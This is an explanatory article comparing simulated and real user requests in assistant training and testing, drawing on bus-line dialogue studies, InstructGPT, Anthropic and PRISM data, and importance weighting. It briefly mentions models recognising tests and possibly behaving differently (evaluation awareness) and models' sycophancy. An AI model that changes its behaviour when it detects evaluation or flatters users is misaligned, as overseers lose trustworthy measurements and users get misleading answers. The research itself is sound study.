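# Simulated users in alignment data and how their requests differ from real ones

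## Simulated users and real requests

A simulated user is a person or language model that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant without having the user's need. Examples include an annotator paid to think up a question about tax law and a model told to play an annoyed airline customer. A real request comes from someone who wants the answer for their own purposes. Developers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train and test their models on both kinds of message. If the simulated messages are easier, politer or calmer than the real ones, an assistant can do well in training and testing but worse with the public. Researchers call the difference in results between simulated users and real people the sim-to-real gap.

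### Where user messages come from

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. Post-training uses example conversations and scores for the model's answers to turn it into an assistant. Each example needs a message for the assistant to answer, and developers get these messages from people they pay, other models and logs of real use. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under the EU's AI Act, lists all three sources. It covers data that vendors and experienced professionals created, examples that models generated for purposes including instruction following and safety, and interactions with individual users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs.

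Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly states that training may include chats, if users send feedback or otherwise allow it, and data from employees' use of internal models. The system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, adds that crowd workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave. Neither company gives the share of each source, so outsiders cannot tell how much of an assistant's training came from people who needed an answer.

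In the simplest kind of post-training, developers pair a user message with a good answer and train the model to reproduce that answer. In preference training, the model writes several answers and a person or another model picks the best. Reinforcement learning can use whole conversations, in which the simulated user also responds to the assistant's answers. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, gave a simulator a goal that the assistant could not see, such as making a text more concise. The simulator wrote an opening message and then reacted to each answer, sending at most five messages in all. Two judge models that could see the goal read the finished conversation and scored it from 0 to 10. Training then made the assistant more likely to repeat behaviour that led to high scores.

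Testing works in much the same way, but without the learning step. A tester can send a fixed list of messages or let a simulator converse with the assistant. A tester can also take a prefix, which is a conversation up to a chosen user turn, and have the model generate a new continuation.

Most model-based simulators are role-played users, which are ordinary assistant models instructed to act as a user. Researchers make a trained user simulator by fine-tuning a model to write user messages, using the user side of real conversations.

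Suh and colleagues give scale, cost and safety as the reasons for simulating users. Safety matters because an undertrained model can harm a real person. Privacy is another reason, because an invented question about a diagnosis exposes no patient. Simulation also makes tests repeatable, because a developer can run the same simulated customer against every new version of a model, while a real customer can't ask for help with a solved problem as if it were new.

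### Four properties of a request

Simulated and real requests can differ in many ways, including length, spelling and subject. Task difficulty, interaction difficulty, hostility and emotional content most directly affect how well an assistant handles a request. The sample requests below are invented.

Task difficulty is how hard a request is to fulfil once the assistant fully understands it. "Plan the shortest route through these 40 addresses, each with its own two-hour delivery window" is hard even though the request is clear. Testers usually measure task difficulty by the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task, but that rate also depends on the assistant and on who plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who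 volunteered all the relevant information and never showed real frustration. Models' direct ratings of difficulty can also be biased. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates of how hard students would find test questions tended towards "easy" and agreed with one another better than with the students' actual results. Larger models were not reliably better.

Interaction difficulty is how hard it is to find out what the user wants, because the request is vague, partial, mistaken or changing. The request "can you redo it like the other one but less stiff" calls for a trivial rewrite, but the assistant has to work out what "it" and "the other one" are. Such requests are common because typing takes effort and people rarely state everything they want at the start, as Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue*. One way to measure interaction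 difficulty is to keep the tasks fixed, change the user, and see how far the success rate falls. On the coding and mathematics problems in *Flipping the Dialogue*, GPT-4o succeeded 74.6% of the time with a role-played user and 57.4% with a trained user simulator. However, the success rate can fall either because the simulator is realistically vague or because it fails to pass on a requirement.

A hostile request aims to obtain harmful help or to make the assistant break its rules. "Write my neighbour a text that looks like it's from her bank, so she sends me her PIN" is hostile. "How much ibuprofen is poisonous for a toddler? She got into the cupboard" is sensitive but not hostile. A filter that flags words such as "poison" would catch the worried parent's question and miss the fraud. Some test sets exist to expose this confusion. XSTest, for example, contains 250 safe prompts that testers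 use to count needless refusals (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*).

A model judge, a model that labels or scores text, can take context into account, but someone has to set its threshold. Kaur gives the example of a stricter judge that flags borderline answers, which produces a higher harm rate for the same assistant. The threshold affects counts of hostile requests in the same way, so two figures are comparable only if the same rule produced both.

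Emotional content is feeling expressed in a request or a reaction, from irritation with the assistant to personal distress. The message "thats the third time youve given me the same wrong answer" plainly shows irritation but contains nothing that a list of emotion words would catch. Human raters would notice it, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge and check it against a few people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had a model describe how each user behaved, including tone and politeness, and grouped similar descriptions. They then showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same group. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The groups are therefore coherent, but the participants saw only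 the descriptions, not the conversations, so they could not have noticed if a description misread the user's tone.

Comparing the raw text of conversations, without the descriptions, works worse. When Mehri and colleagues did this, every simulator looked close to real users because conversations about the same task share so much vocabulary.

Good average agreement with human raters is also weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than it seems. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of judges that score summaries, found that judges can agree with people about quality but differ from them in which cases are hard to judge. If a judge makes more errors on terse, misspelt messages than on tidy ones, some of the measured difference between real and simulated users will come from those errors.

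### When the mix changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of requests developers used to train or test a model and the mix it receives in use. It can make a test misleading even if every simulated request is realistic. In this invented example, an assistant fails on 2% of plain requests, 20% of vague ones and 40% of hostile ones.

| Type of request | Failure rate | Share of simulated requests | Share of real requests | Failures, simulated mix | Failures, real mix |
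|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2% | 90% | 60% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Vague | 20% | 8% | 35% | 1.6% | 7.0% |
| Hostile | 40% | 2% | 5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 4.2% | 10.2% |

The test predicts that 4.2% of conversations will fail, but 10.2% fail in use, even though the assistant is the same. Most of the increase comes from vague requests, which add 5.4 percentage points. Hostile requests add 1.2, and the smaller share of plain requests subtracts 0.6.

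If the tester knows both mixes, there is a standard correction, which statisticians call importance weighting. Each simulated request x gets the weight

w(x) = p_real(x) / p_sim(x),

where p_real(x) is the share of such requests in real use and p_sim(x) their share in the simulation. With f(x) for the failure rate, the weighted average over the simulated requests equals the average over the real ones, because p_sim cancels:

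Σ p_sim(x) · w(x) · f(x) = Σ p_real(x) · f(x).

In the example, each plain request gets a weight of 0.67 (60/90), each vague one 4.4 (35/8), and each hostile one 2.5 (5/2). The weighted failure rate is 10.2%.

The correction assumes that the assistant fails on simulated vague requests exactly as often as on real ones. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes the case the correction was made for, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If the real vague requests are vaguer than the simulated ones and the assistant fails on 30% of them, the true failure rate is 13.7%, but the weighted estimate is still 10.2% because nothing in the simulated data reveals the difference. Sorting requests into finer types helps only if the simulator also produces those types.

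Large weights also make the estimate noisy. In a set of 1,000 simulated conversations, one extra failure moves the weighted result by 0.07 percentage points if the request is plain and by 0.44 if it is vague. Kimura and Hino describe the basic weighting method as correct on average but numerically unstable in small samples. The usual remedies limit or shrink the largest weights, which makes the result more stable but biases it.

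Weighting cannot correct for requests that the simulator never produces. Their p_sim is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there are no conversations to weight. If the simulator in the example wrote 92% plain requests, 8% vague ones and no hostile ones, weighting would yield 8.2%. That is 2 points too low, and a million more conversations would not close the gap. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, state the condition formally: any prompt that can occur in the target mix must be able to occur in the source mix. The method does well under favourable conditions. They predicted how four code-writing models would score on one collection of programming problems from the models' scores on another, with an average error of about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two collections shared a subject, and the researchers warn that the condition is hard to meet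 across subjects or languages. Much of the theory avoids this difficulty by assumption. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), a large part of existing work assumes that the ratio has an upper limit or that its exact value is known.

Mehri and colleagues distinguish two faults in simulators that correspond to this limit. A simulator can show behaviour that real users rarely show, which small weights can correct. It can also omit behaviour that real users show, and if that behaviour is wholly absent, someone has to collect new data.

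### Real requests can be unrepresentative too

A test set can consist entirely of real requests and still misstate how often an assistant fails. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the tests that AI companies usually run before a release as a mix of synthetic, handwritten and real prompts that testers chose to be difficult, severe or adversarial. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real users' prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved in response. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still reports results on challenging requests from production, alongside attacks by human testers. Such sets are good for comparing two models on hard cases, but they don't measure the share of conversations that go wrong. In the invented example, a set of real hostile requests would show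 a 40% failure rate, compared with 10.2% in use.

Kaur compared two well-known sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from a public chat log to measure how far the test prompts differ from ordinary use. On a scale of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the users' queries. This difference matters most when a model passes the test. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its harm rate for requests of that kind is below 0.57%, with 95% confidence. That result sets no limit on the harm rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between the mix of requests in the test and the mix in deployment. Kaur adds that the test sets may still resemble what real attackers send, which nobody can check without a large public collection of real attacks.

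Testers have good reason to select conversations rather than sample them at random, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance weighting again. The method is more reliable here because the tester sets the odds of selection and therefore knows the weights. When testers pick prompts because an earlier model failed on them, those odds are unknown. Models can also recognise selected and handwritten tests more easily, and this evaluation awareness may change their behaviour.

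A representative sample would give every request made to a service in a given period the same chance of inclusion. Public logs aren't representative in this sense because they contain only the conversations of people who agreed to share them. WildChat, a public log from 2023 and 2024, came from people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Company logs have gaps too. Williams and colleagues used only chats from users who allow OpenAI to use their chats to improve its models, and left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

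People who write about an illness or a debt probably have more reason than most to keep a chat private. If so, personal and distressed requests are rarer in the logs than in actual use. Kimura and Hino give a weight for this situation too, which is the overall probability that a conversation enters the sample divided by the probability for conversations of that type. Estimating the second probability would require counting, by type, the conversations that people declined to share.

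## Recruited and real callers on a bus information line

Long before chat assistants, researchers tested telephone systems with simulated users, recruits who were given made-up errands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the Let's Go system to give out Pittsburgh bus times by voice. From March 2005 it answered the county transit authority's information line on nights and weekends, when no operators were on duty. Recruits and the public could call the same software, so researchers could directly compare the two groups.

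Raux, Langner and colleagues (2005), in *Let's go public! taking a spoken dialog system to the real world*, describe the bus line's first three weeks of public use. People called from the street or from rooms with loud televisions and crying babies. Some callers were very patient, others were sarcastic, and some hung up and dialled again when a call went badly. The speech recogniser's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words against the words actually spoken, was 68%. Raux and colleagues had measured 17% for native speakers and 43% for non-native speakers with the same recogniser under more controlled conditions. An annotator judged 43.3% of the public's calls successful. In a smaller labelled sample, 30.8% of calls contained at least one turn with signs of frustration, such as sighs or swearing.

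### One system, two groups of callers

In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) first surveyed 15 published experiments to find out what a normal laboratory test looked like. Each experiment had between 10 and 72 participants, mostly students or colleagues of the researchers. All but one set fixed tasks. Only one recruited likely users of the system, through a market research company.

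Ai and colleagues then ran a conventional laboratory test, in which thirty-nine native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh called Let's Go from a landline. Each had three tasks, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 p.m., and was meant to make a separate call for each. Maps and pictures conveyed the tasks, so that written instructions wouldn't influence the callers' wording. The recruits had two minutes to practise and received no bonus for completing a task. After excluding calls that combined tasks, the researchers had 102 conversations. They compared these with 200 calls that the public made to the same version of the system on two weekdays and two weekend days.

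Recruits used more words per turn, took more turns per call and spoke faster than real callers. Real callers more often interrupted the system, asked for help, used the phone's keypad and said things the system could not interpret. Ai and colleagues published these differences as charts without the underlying rates, so the direction of each is clear but its exact size is not. They suggest that recruits were more patient and tried harder, while real callers may have been distracted by the street or worried about missing a bus.

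When the system opened with "What can I do for you?", most real callers gave a route number, because they already knew their bus and wanted its times. Recruits often began with a departure point or destination, as their tasks suggested. A fifth of the real callers' opening turns contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the recruits'.

The system completed 80.7% of the recruits' calls and 67% of the public's. The recruits' tasks were not all easy, since one required a change of buses, which the system did not explicitly handle. Ai and colleagues counted a call as complete once the system had looked something up and announced a result, even a wrong one. Raux, Bohus and colleagues (2006), in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System*, checked a similar measure by hand and found that only 79% of completed calls had succeeded. At that rate, about 53% of the public's calls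 would have succeeded. Nobody made the same check on the recruits' calls, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the measured gap of about 14 percentage points.

Ai and colleagues don't report how often callers gave up, but Raux and colleagues found that 10% of calls in the line's first year ended without the caller taking a single turn. A recruit with a task sheet has little reason to hang up that early. *Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) compared usability tests of another bus timetable line with 30 months of real use. The figures for explicit requests to quit were 65% and 3%. The higher one presumably comes from the tests, because real callers can hang up once they have heard the time of their bus. In real use, early calls also differed significantly from later ones.

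### When the best system in testing was not the best in use

*Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) extends the comparison to systems that four teams, including the one at Carnegie Mellon, built for the same bus line. In the controlled test, the callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world. A web page gave them eight scenarios, mostly in pictures, and they called each system twice. The organisers then connected three of the systems to the public line for 14 days each in July and August 2010. This time people labelled success by hand, so a wrong answer counted as a failure.

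| System | Success, researchers | Success, public | Word error rate, researchers | Word error rate, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

SYS2, a graduate student's class project, succeeded in only about 38% of the researchers' calls, partly because of connection problems. The organisers did not offer it to the public.

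The researchers made fewer than 100 calls to each system, so the small declines for SYS1 and SYS4 could be due to chance. SYS3 fell by 25 points, which is far too much to be chance, and lost first place to SYS4. A team that relied on the controlled results would have chosen SYS3, even though SYS4 did better with real callers.

When researchers called SYS3, it was right every time it reported that it had no such bus or didn't cover the route. It gave the public that kind of answer twice as often, in 30% of calls, and about 60% of those answers were wrong. Calls that ended with no answer rose from 1.3% with researchers to 14% with the public, although some of those callers may have hung up because their bus arrived.

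Black and colleagues attribute much of this to speech recognition. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably kept the public's replies short and predictable. SYS3 gave callers more freedom and confirmed their answers less often than the other systems did, so its calls were the fastest. The researchers who called in the controlled test may have spoken much the same way whatever the prompt. If so, that test could not show the advantage of SYS4's stricter questions. For all three systems, the public's calls were shorter and had fewer words per turn than those in the controlled test.

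The hand labels also show that an automatic measure like the one in the 2007 study can be misleading. By those labels, SYS1's success rate fell by 5 points and SYS3's by 25. If any answer had counted as success, the drops would have appeared to be 15 and 13 points.

### Simulated callers made of rules and probabilities

Some projects used simulators because they needed more conversations than recruits could supply. Researchers had begun to use reinforcement learning to find a dialogue strategy, the rule that decides what the system does next. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) estimates that this training needed on the order of ten thousand dialogues, while a typical collection of recorded dialogues had on the order of a thousand.

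Most of these programs exchanged dialogue acts, which are labels for what a message does, rather than speech or sentences. For example, "I want to go to London" becomes *provide information, destination, London*. The simplest simulator, the bigram model, uses only the system's last act and picks a reply at random, weighted by how often each reply followed that act in recorded dialogues. Because it has no goal, it can ask for the airport in one turn and for downtown in the next.

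The agenda-based simulator of Schatzmann and colleagues avoids this by giving the simulated caller a goal and an ordered list of things to say. Their own example is a search for a bar, but an invented bus query works the same way:

1. The simulator draws a goal at random. It consists of constraints (from Oakland, to the airport, at 7 p.m.) and requests (the route number and the departure time).
2. It turns the goal into an agenda, a stack of pending acts. Three acts that state the constraints go on top, then two that ask for the missing information, and a goodbye goes at the bottom.
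3. It draws a number, usually a small one, and takes that many acts off the top. If the number is one, the caller gives only the starting point, Oakland.
4. Suppose the system mishears this as Oakmont and asks for the time. Each item in the system's message adds one act to the agenda. The wrong stop adds a correction and the question adds the answer "7 p.m.", with the correction on top.
5. The simulator deletes duplicates, such as the second copy of "7 p.m.", and any request that the system has already answered. It then returns to step 3, and the call continues until the caller reaches the goodbye.

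The goal can also change on the way. If the system has no matching bus, for example, the caller may drop the time constraint. The mathematics stays small because each item in the system's message triggers its own addition. For a message with M items, the probability of a particular set of additions is

P(additions | message, goal) = ∏ P(addition i | item i, goal), for i = 1 to M.

Each factor is a simple probability, such as the chance that the caller corrects a wrong stop directly rather than just repeating the right one. Developers can set these probabilities by hand, so the simulator works without recorded conversations.

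Schatzmann and colleagues trained a tourist information system on such simulated dialogues, and its performance levelled off after about 25,000 of them. They then tested it with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 tasks (90.6%), and took this as evidence that the strategy it had learned works well for real users. But the 40 people were recruits, like those in the Let's Go experiment. They were looking for assigned bars, hotels and restaurants in a fictitious town, and every task had a solution. The result therefore shows that a strategy trained on simulated users works with recruits, who are also a kind of simulated user.

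### A strategy that only suits its own simulator

Two years earlier, *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) had tested strategies on simulators they were not trained on, a check that researchers later repeated with language models. The three simulators were built from the same 697 recorded dialogues about travel bookings. They were the bigram model; the Levin model, which allows only replies that suit the system's question; and the Pietquin model, which adds a simple goal, memory and level of satisfaction. The recordings came from a US research programme called Communicator. According to *Let's Go Lab* (Eskenazi, Black and colleagues, 2008), callers in Communicator's evaluations were paid to plan scripted flights, so the simulators imitated people who were playing a role.

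The system had to obtain four details of a flight: origin, destination, date and time. It earned 25 points for each detail it obtained and another 25 when the caller confirmed it, and lost one point for every action it took. The strategy trained on the bigram model scored 129.9 with that model, 20% above the best of four handwritten systems. It scored 62.9 with the Pietquin model, well below good handwritten systems. Strategies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models still did well with the bigram model.

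The bigram strategy failed because it often repeated a detail back without asking anything, then waited for a reply. The bigram model had learned from the recordings that callers say something after such a turn, but it could not represent that callers have no reason to reply to a correct statement that comes without a question. The Pietquin model usually stayed silent after these statements, so the system wasted many turns.

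All three strategies also opened by asking for all four details at once. On average, they requested more than 90% of the missing details in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the handwritten systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that with real people, the system would misrecognise more of the replies to so many questions at once, and more callers would hang up. None of the simulators allowed for this, so the habit scored well on all of them, and switching between them could not reveal the problem.

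The researchers checked whether recorded dialogues that resembled a learned strategy had gone better than others, but did not try the strategies on people. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the bigram one. This supports the ranking of the two, but it's weak evidence that either would work in practice.

### What carries over to typed chat

Recruited callers differed from the public in their surroundings, tasks, pay and stake in the answer. No study described here varied one of these while holding the others fixed, so the importance of each for typed chat is a matter of judgement.

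Background noise, interruptions, speaking speed and misheard words have no close equivalent in typing. Typed messages contain misspellings, but nothing close to a 40% word error rate. Recognition errors seem to explain much of SYS3's decline, so its 25-point drop is a poor guide to the size of the gap for a chat assistant.

The Let's Go recruits were given a starting point, a destination and a time, which were the details the system needed. Real callers started with a route number, or asked about a bus the system did not cover. Assigned goals can cause the same problem in chat. An annotator or simulator working from a written brief knows from the start what to ask for, while a real user may still be working it out. Assigned goals therefore tend to remove difficulty from the interaction, even when the task itself is hard.

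Payment can also give annotators a reason to finish conversations that real users would leave. The agenda-based caller is a program that shows the same persistence because it has no rule for giving up.

A simulated user's lack of stake in the answer may matter most when that user also judges the assistant. In the Spoken Dialog Challenge, 33% of the bus times that SYS1 gave researchers, who had no bus to catch, were wrong, compared with 13% of those it gave the public. The figures for SYS3 were 11% and 6%, and for SYS4 19% and 8%. The public may have caught more of the systems' misunderstandings before the lookup, because they knew the city and needed the right bus. Like the researchers, an annotator who invents a question about tax law doesn't need the answer, and may accept a wrong one that someone with a tax bill would question.

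## Requests written by paid annotators

Before developers had logs of people using assistants, they paid people to write requests. Three examples from 2022 to 2024 are OpenAI's data for InstructGPT, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and the academic dataset PRISM. Developers have since also turned to cheaper sources. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Anthropic's data as early and influential, and UltraFeedback, a later collection of model-generated feedback, as broader and cheaper. OpenAI's filing for GPT-6 Astra shows that paid work continues.

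### InstructGPT: from invented prompts to customers' prompts

To make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI retrained its text-continuing model GPT-3 to follow instructions. It had few real instructions to start from, because customers seldom sent them to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI asked its contractors, or labellers, to write three kinds of prompt:

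- any task the labeller could think of, as long as the tasks were varied
- an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets marked positive or negative
- a task that matched a use people had named when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To keep applicants anonymous, another labeller first turned the applications into vague descriptions.

After training an early InstructGPT, OpenAI collected prompts from customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with its models. The mix of prompt sources varied by training stage.

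| Training stage | Labellers' prompts | Customers' prompts | Labellers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 89% |
| Reward model, which learns to predict how labellers rank answers | 6,623 | 26,584 | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 0% |

The labellers wrote fewer different instructions than the first row suggests, because OpenAI made several prompts from one instruction by swapping the worked examples.

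These records allow a rough comparison of paid and real requests. In the data for supervised training, labellers' prompts had a median length of 324 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 67 for customers' prompts. The worked examples in labellers' prompts probably explain much of that gap. The example answers were shorter for labellers' prompts, with a median of 18 tokens compared with 39 for customers'. Labellers tended to supply more material and ask for less text in return, as in a request to classify a tweet. These figures don't measure task difficulty, since a short answer can still be hard to get right.

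In OpenAI's annotations, 0.9% of the prompts for supervised training are marked as sensitive and 5.1% as ambiguous, compared with 6.9% and 7.9% of those for the reward model. The two sets contain different mixes of labellers' and customers' prompts. If each group wrote sensitive and ambiguous prompts at the same rate in both sets, about 9% of customers' prompts were sensitive and almost none of the labellers' were, while about 9% of customers' prompts and 5% of labellers' were ambiguous. These are estimates, since OpenAI changed the annotation fields during the project and did not annotate every prompt for every field. The sensitive category is also broader than emotional prompts, since OpenAI's screening test for labellers applied the term to anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including politics.

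The training data may also understate how vague customers were, because OpenAI told labellers to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The customers' prompts were not a representative sample of real requests, because they came only from the Playground, not from finished products, and OpenAI removed near-duplicates and capped each customer's prompts at about 200.

Of customers' prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. Public collections of language tasks have a different mix because researchers favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification. To see how much this matters, OpenAI trained separate copies of GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers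 to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%.

InstructGPT had the advantage of reinforcement learning, so a version with only supervised training makes a fairer comparison. Labellers wrote 89% of that version's training prompts. Even so, the FLAN model's answers beat that version's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 model's did so only 26.8% of the time. The paid writers seem to have come closer than the public collections to what customers wanted. However, the judges came from the team that had written the example answers, which probably favoured OpenAI's version.

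### Anthropic's helpfulness conversations

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold whole conversations with an assistant. They were asked to request help with any task the assistant could do in text, such as answering a question, editing a document or discussing a decision. At each turn the worker saw two answers, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. The helpfulness data contain about 118,000 of these choices, or some 30,000 conversations at roughly four choices each. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers.

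Workers chose their own subjects, but Anthropic influenced the choice. When it first reviewed its workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept the best as regulars. It also discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced workers drifted towards esoteric subjects. Anthropic sent the regulars a message suggesting things to try, such as asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, or having the model rewrite an angry email full of swearing to make it friendly. These practices discouraged dull and repetitive questions, which real users often ask.

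Most of the data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, which pays by the task. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this rewarded quick conversations. Workers could also choose the better of two answers, whereas a real user usually gets one and has to deal with it. This may have made the workers' conversations smoother, so they probably contain fewer complaints and corrections than real ones.

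The workers' judgements show most clearly how little they had at stake. Anthropic warned them in its instructions that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites. They still often preferred answers with links that didn't work, which someone who needed the page would have discovered by clicking.

### PRISM: three instructions, the same people

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, varied the instruction and kept the people the same. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. (*PRISM-X* (2026) later built on this data to study personalised training.)

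Each participant was supposed to hold two conversations of each of three types. Unguided conversations could be about anything. Values-guided conversations were to be about "something important to you or that represents your values". Controversy-guided conversations were to be about a subject on which people in the participant's community, culture or country would disagree. Because the same people held all three types, differences between participants can't explain much of the difference between types. But the design isn't a controlled experiment, because participants picked the type just before they wrote, and someone with a subject in mind could choose the type that suited it.

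Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by similarity, which produced 22 topics and left about 30% of prompts unassigned. They then estimated how the type of conversation changed the chance of each topic, holding age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth constant.

| Instruction | Topics it made more likely |
|---|---|
| Unguided | Popular culture, recipes, travel |
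| Values-guided | Relationships, job search, religion |
| Controversy-guided | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion |

The instruction about conversation type shifted the overall mix of topics, and every topic except climate change was significantly linked to type. However, type and personal characteristics together explained just 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, and 11% at most, which left a lot of room for individual choice.

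The researchers did not measure emotion, but some of the topics that became more common under the values instruction include personal troubles, as in the prompt "I can't find a job and I don't know what to do." Controversial subjects brought little overt hostility. An automatic filter flagged 0.06% of the dataset's texts for content such as hate or violence, although Kirk and colleagues warn that it may have missed a lot.

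The instruction also affected which models ranked highest. The open model zephyr-7b ranked near the top in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and the reverse was true of claude-2. A developer who compared them on only one type of conversation could easily have picked the wrong model for another use.

Even the unguided conversations differed from ordinary use. In a survey beforehand, 37% of participants reported using language models for professional work and 27% for programming help, yet none of the 22 topics is programming. One reason may be that the researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words, too few for most such work. Participants' prompts averaged 13 words. Participants had to send at least two messages per conversation, and many stopped after the second. A few opened by pasting in part of the instructions, such as "talk to the model about something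 important".

### Little direct evidence on difficulty and emotion

Research from 2025 and 2026 provides little evidence on whether paid writers' requests are easier or calmer than real ones. It mostly compares real users with models. Mehri and colleagues, for instance, compared 24 model-based simulators with WildChat users. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that generated questions about a university averaged 15.7 words, while students' own questions averaged 6.8.

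The closest recent comparison is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It examines users' claims in three datasets. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made more invalid claims than Anthropic's crowdworkers. They also showed low openness more often, which presumably means that they resisted correction. Mistaken users who won't reconsider are difficult to deal with, so Anthropic's paid conversations were probably easier in this respect.

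The third dataset, Community Alignment, complicates that reading. Its writers were also recruited. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), they usually chose their own subject and used a prepared opening in only about 2% of cases. Yet their conversations contained relatively more about morals, relationships and how they saw themselves, while Anthropic's were mostly about facts, so two groups of recruited writers can differ a good deal. Because the datasets also differ in age, models and instructions, and visitors to Chatbot Arena often come to test models, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of payment.

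### Are requests realistic because people wrote them?

One argument for paying people to write requests is that they write like people. PRISM partly supports this. Its prompts include misspellings, fragments and abrupt questions such as "do i look fat?", and one participant opened with "Hi, I'm lonely, how are you?" Some paid writers also have a real need. The participant who said they couldn't find a job may well have been looking for one. In *Beyond Turing* (2019), crowdworkers paid to try a dialogue service could come back unpaid if they found it useful, and the paper counts those return visits as real use.

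Payment gives people a reason to write even when they don't need anything. *Beyond Turing* points out that a paid worker is there to finish a task. PRISM participants had six conversations to complete, and those who pasted in the instructions probably had no question of their own.

An invented request also lacks context. A real user who wants help softening an angry email knows who will read it, what prompted it and how far they can soften it without giving in. They may forget to mention any of this, and then the assistant has to ask or guess. An annotator who made up the email has no such background, and so has no reason to object that the friendlier version concedes too much.

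Scripts make paid annotators' requests even less like real ones. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) discusses MultiWOZ, a dataset in which people followed scripts to book restaurants, hotels and trains. One asked for "a place to dine at" in the south with Chinese food, when the usual request would be just "Chinese restaurant". The annotators also finished each booking before starting the next, so nobody changed their choice of restaurant to fit a train time.

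A paid writer seldom suffers from a bad answer. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some participants gave a bad model the top score because an offensive model was more interesting to talk to. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identified 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant gave the same answer to the same prompt two scores that were 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. Real users might be inconsistent too, and 44 selected cases don't show how common the problem is. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), which relied on Mechanical Turk workers, warns that their incentives differ from those of actual users and that its findings may not carry over.

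These are good reasons to expect a difference, but they don't show how large it is. Some workers in *Beyond Turing* came back unpaid, so a better test could compare the same person's paid and unpaid conversations with the same service.

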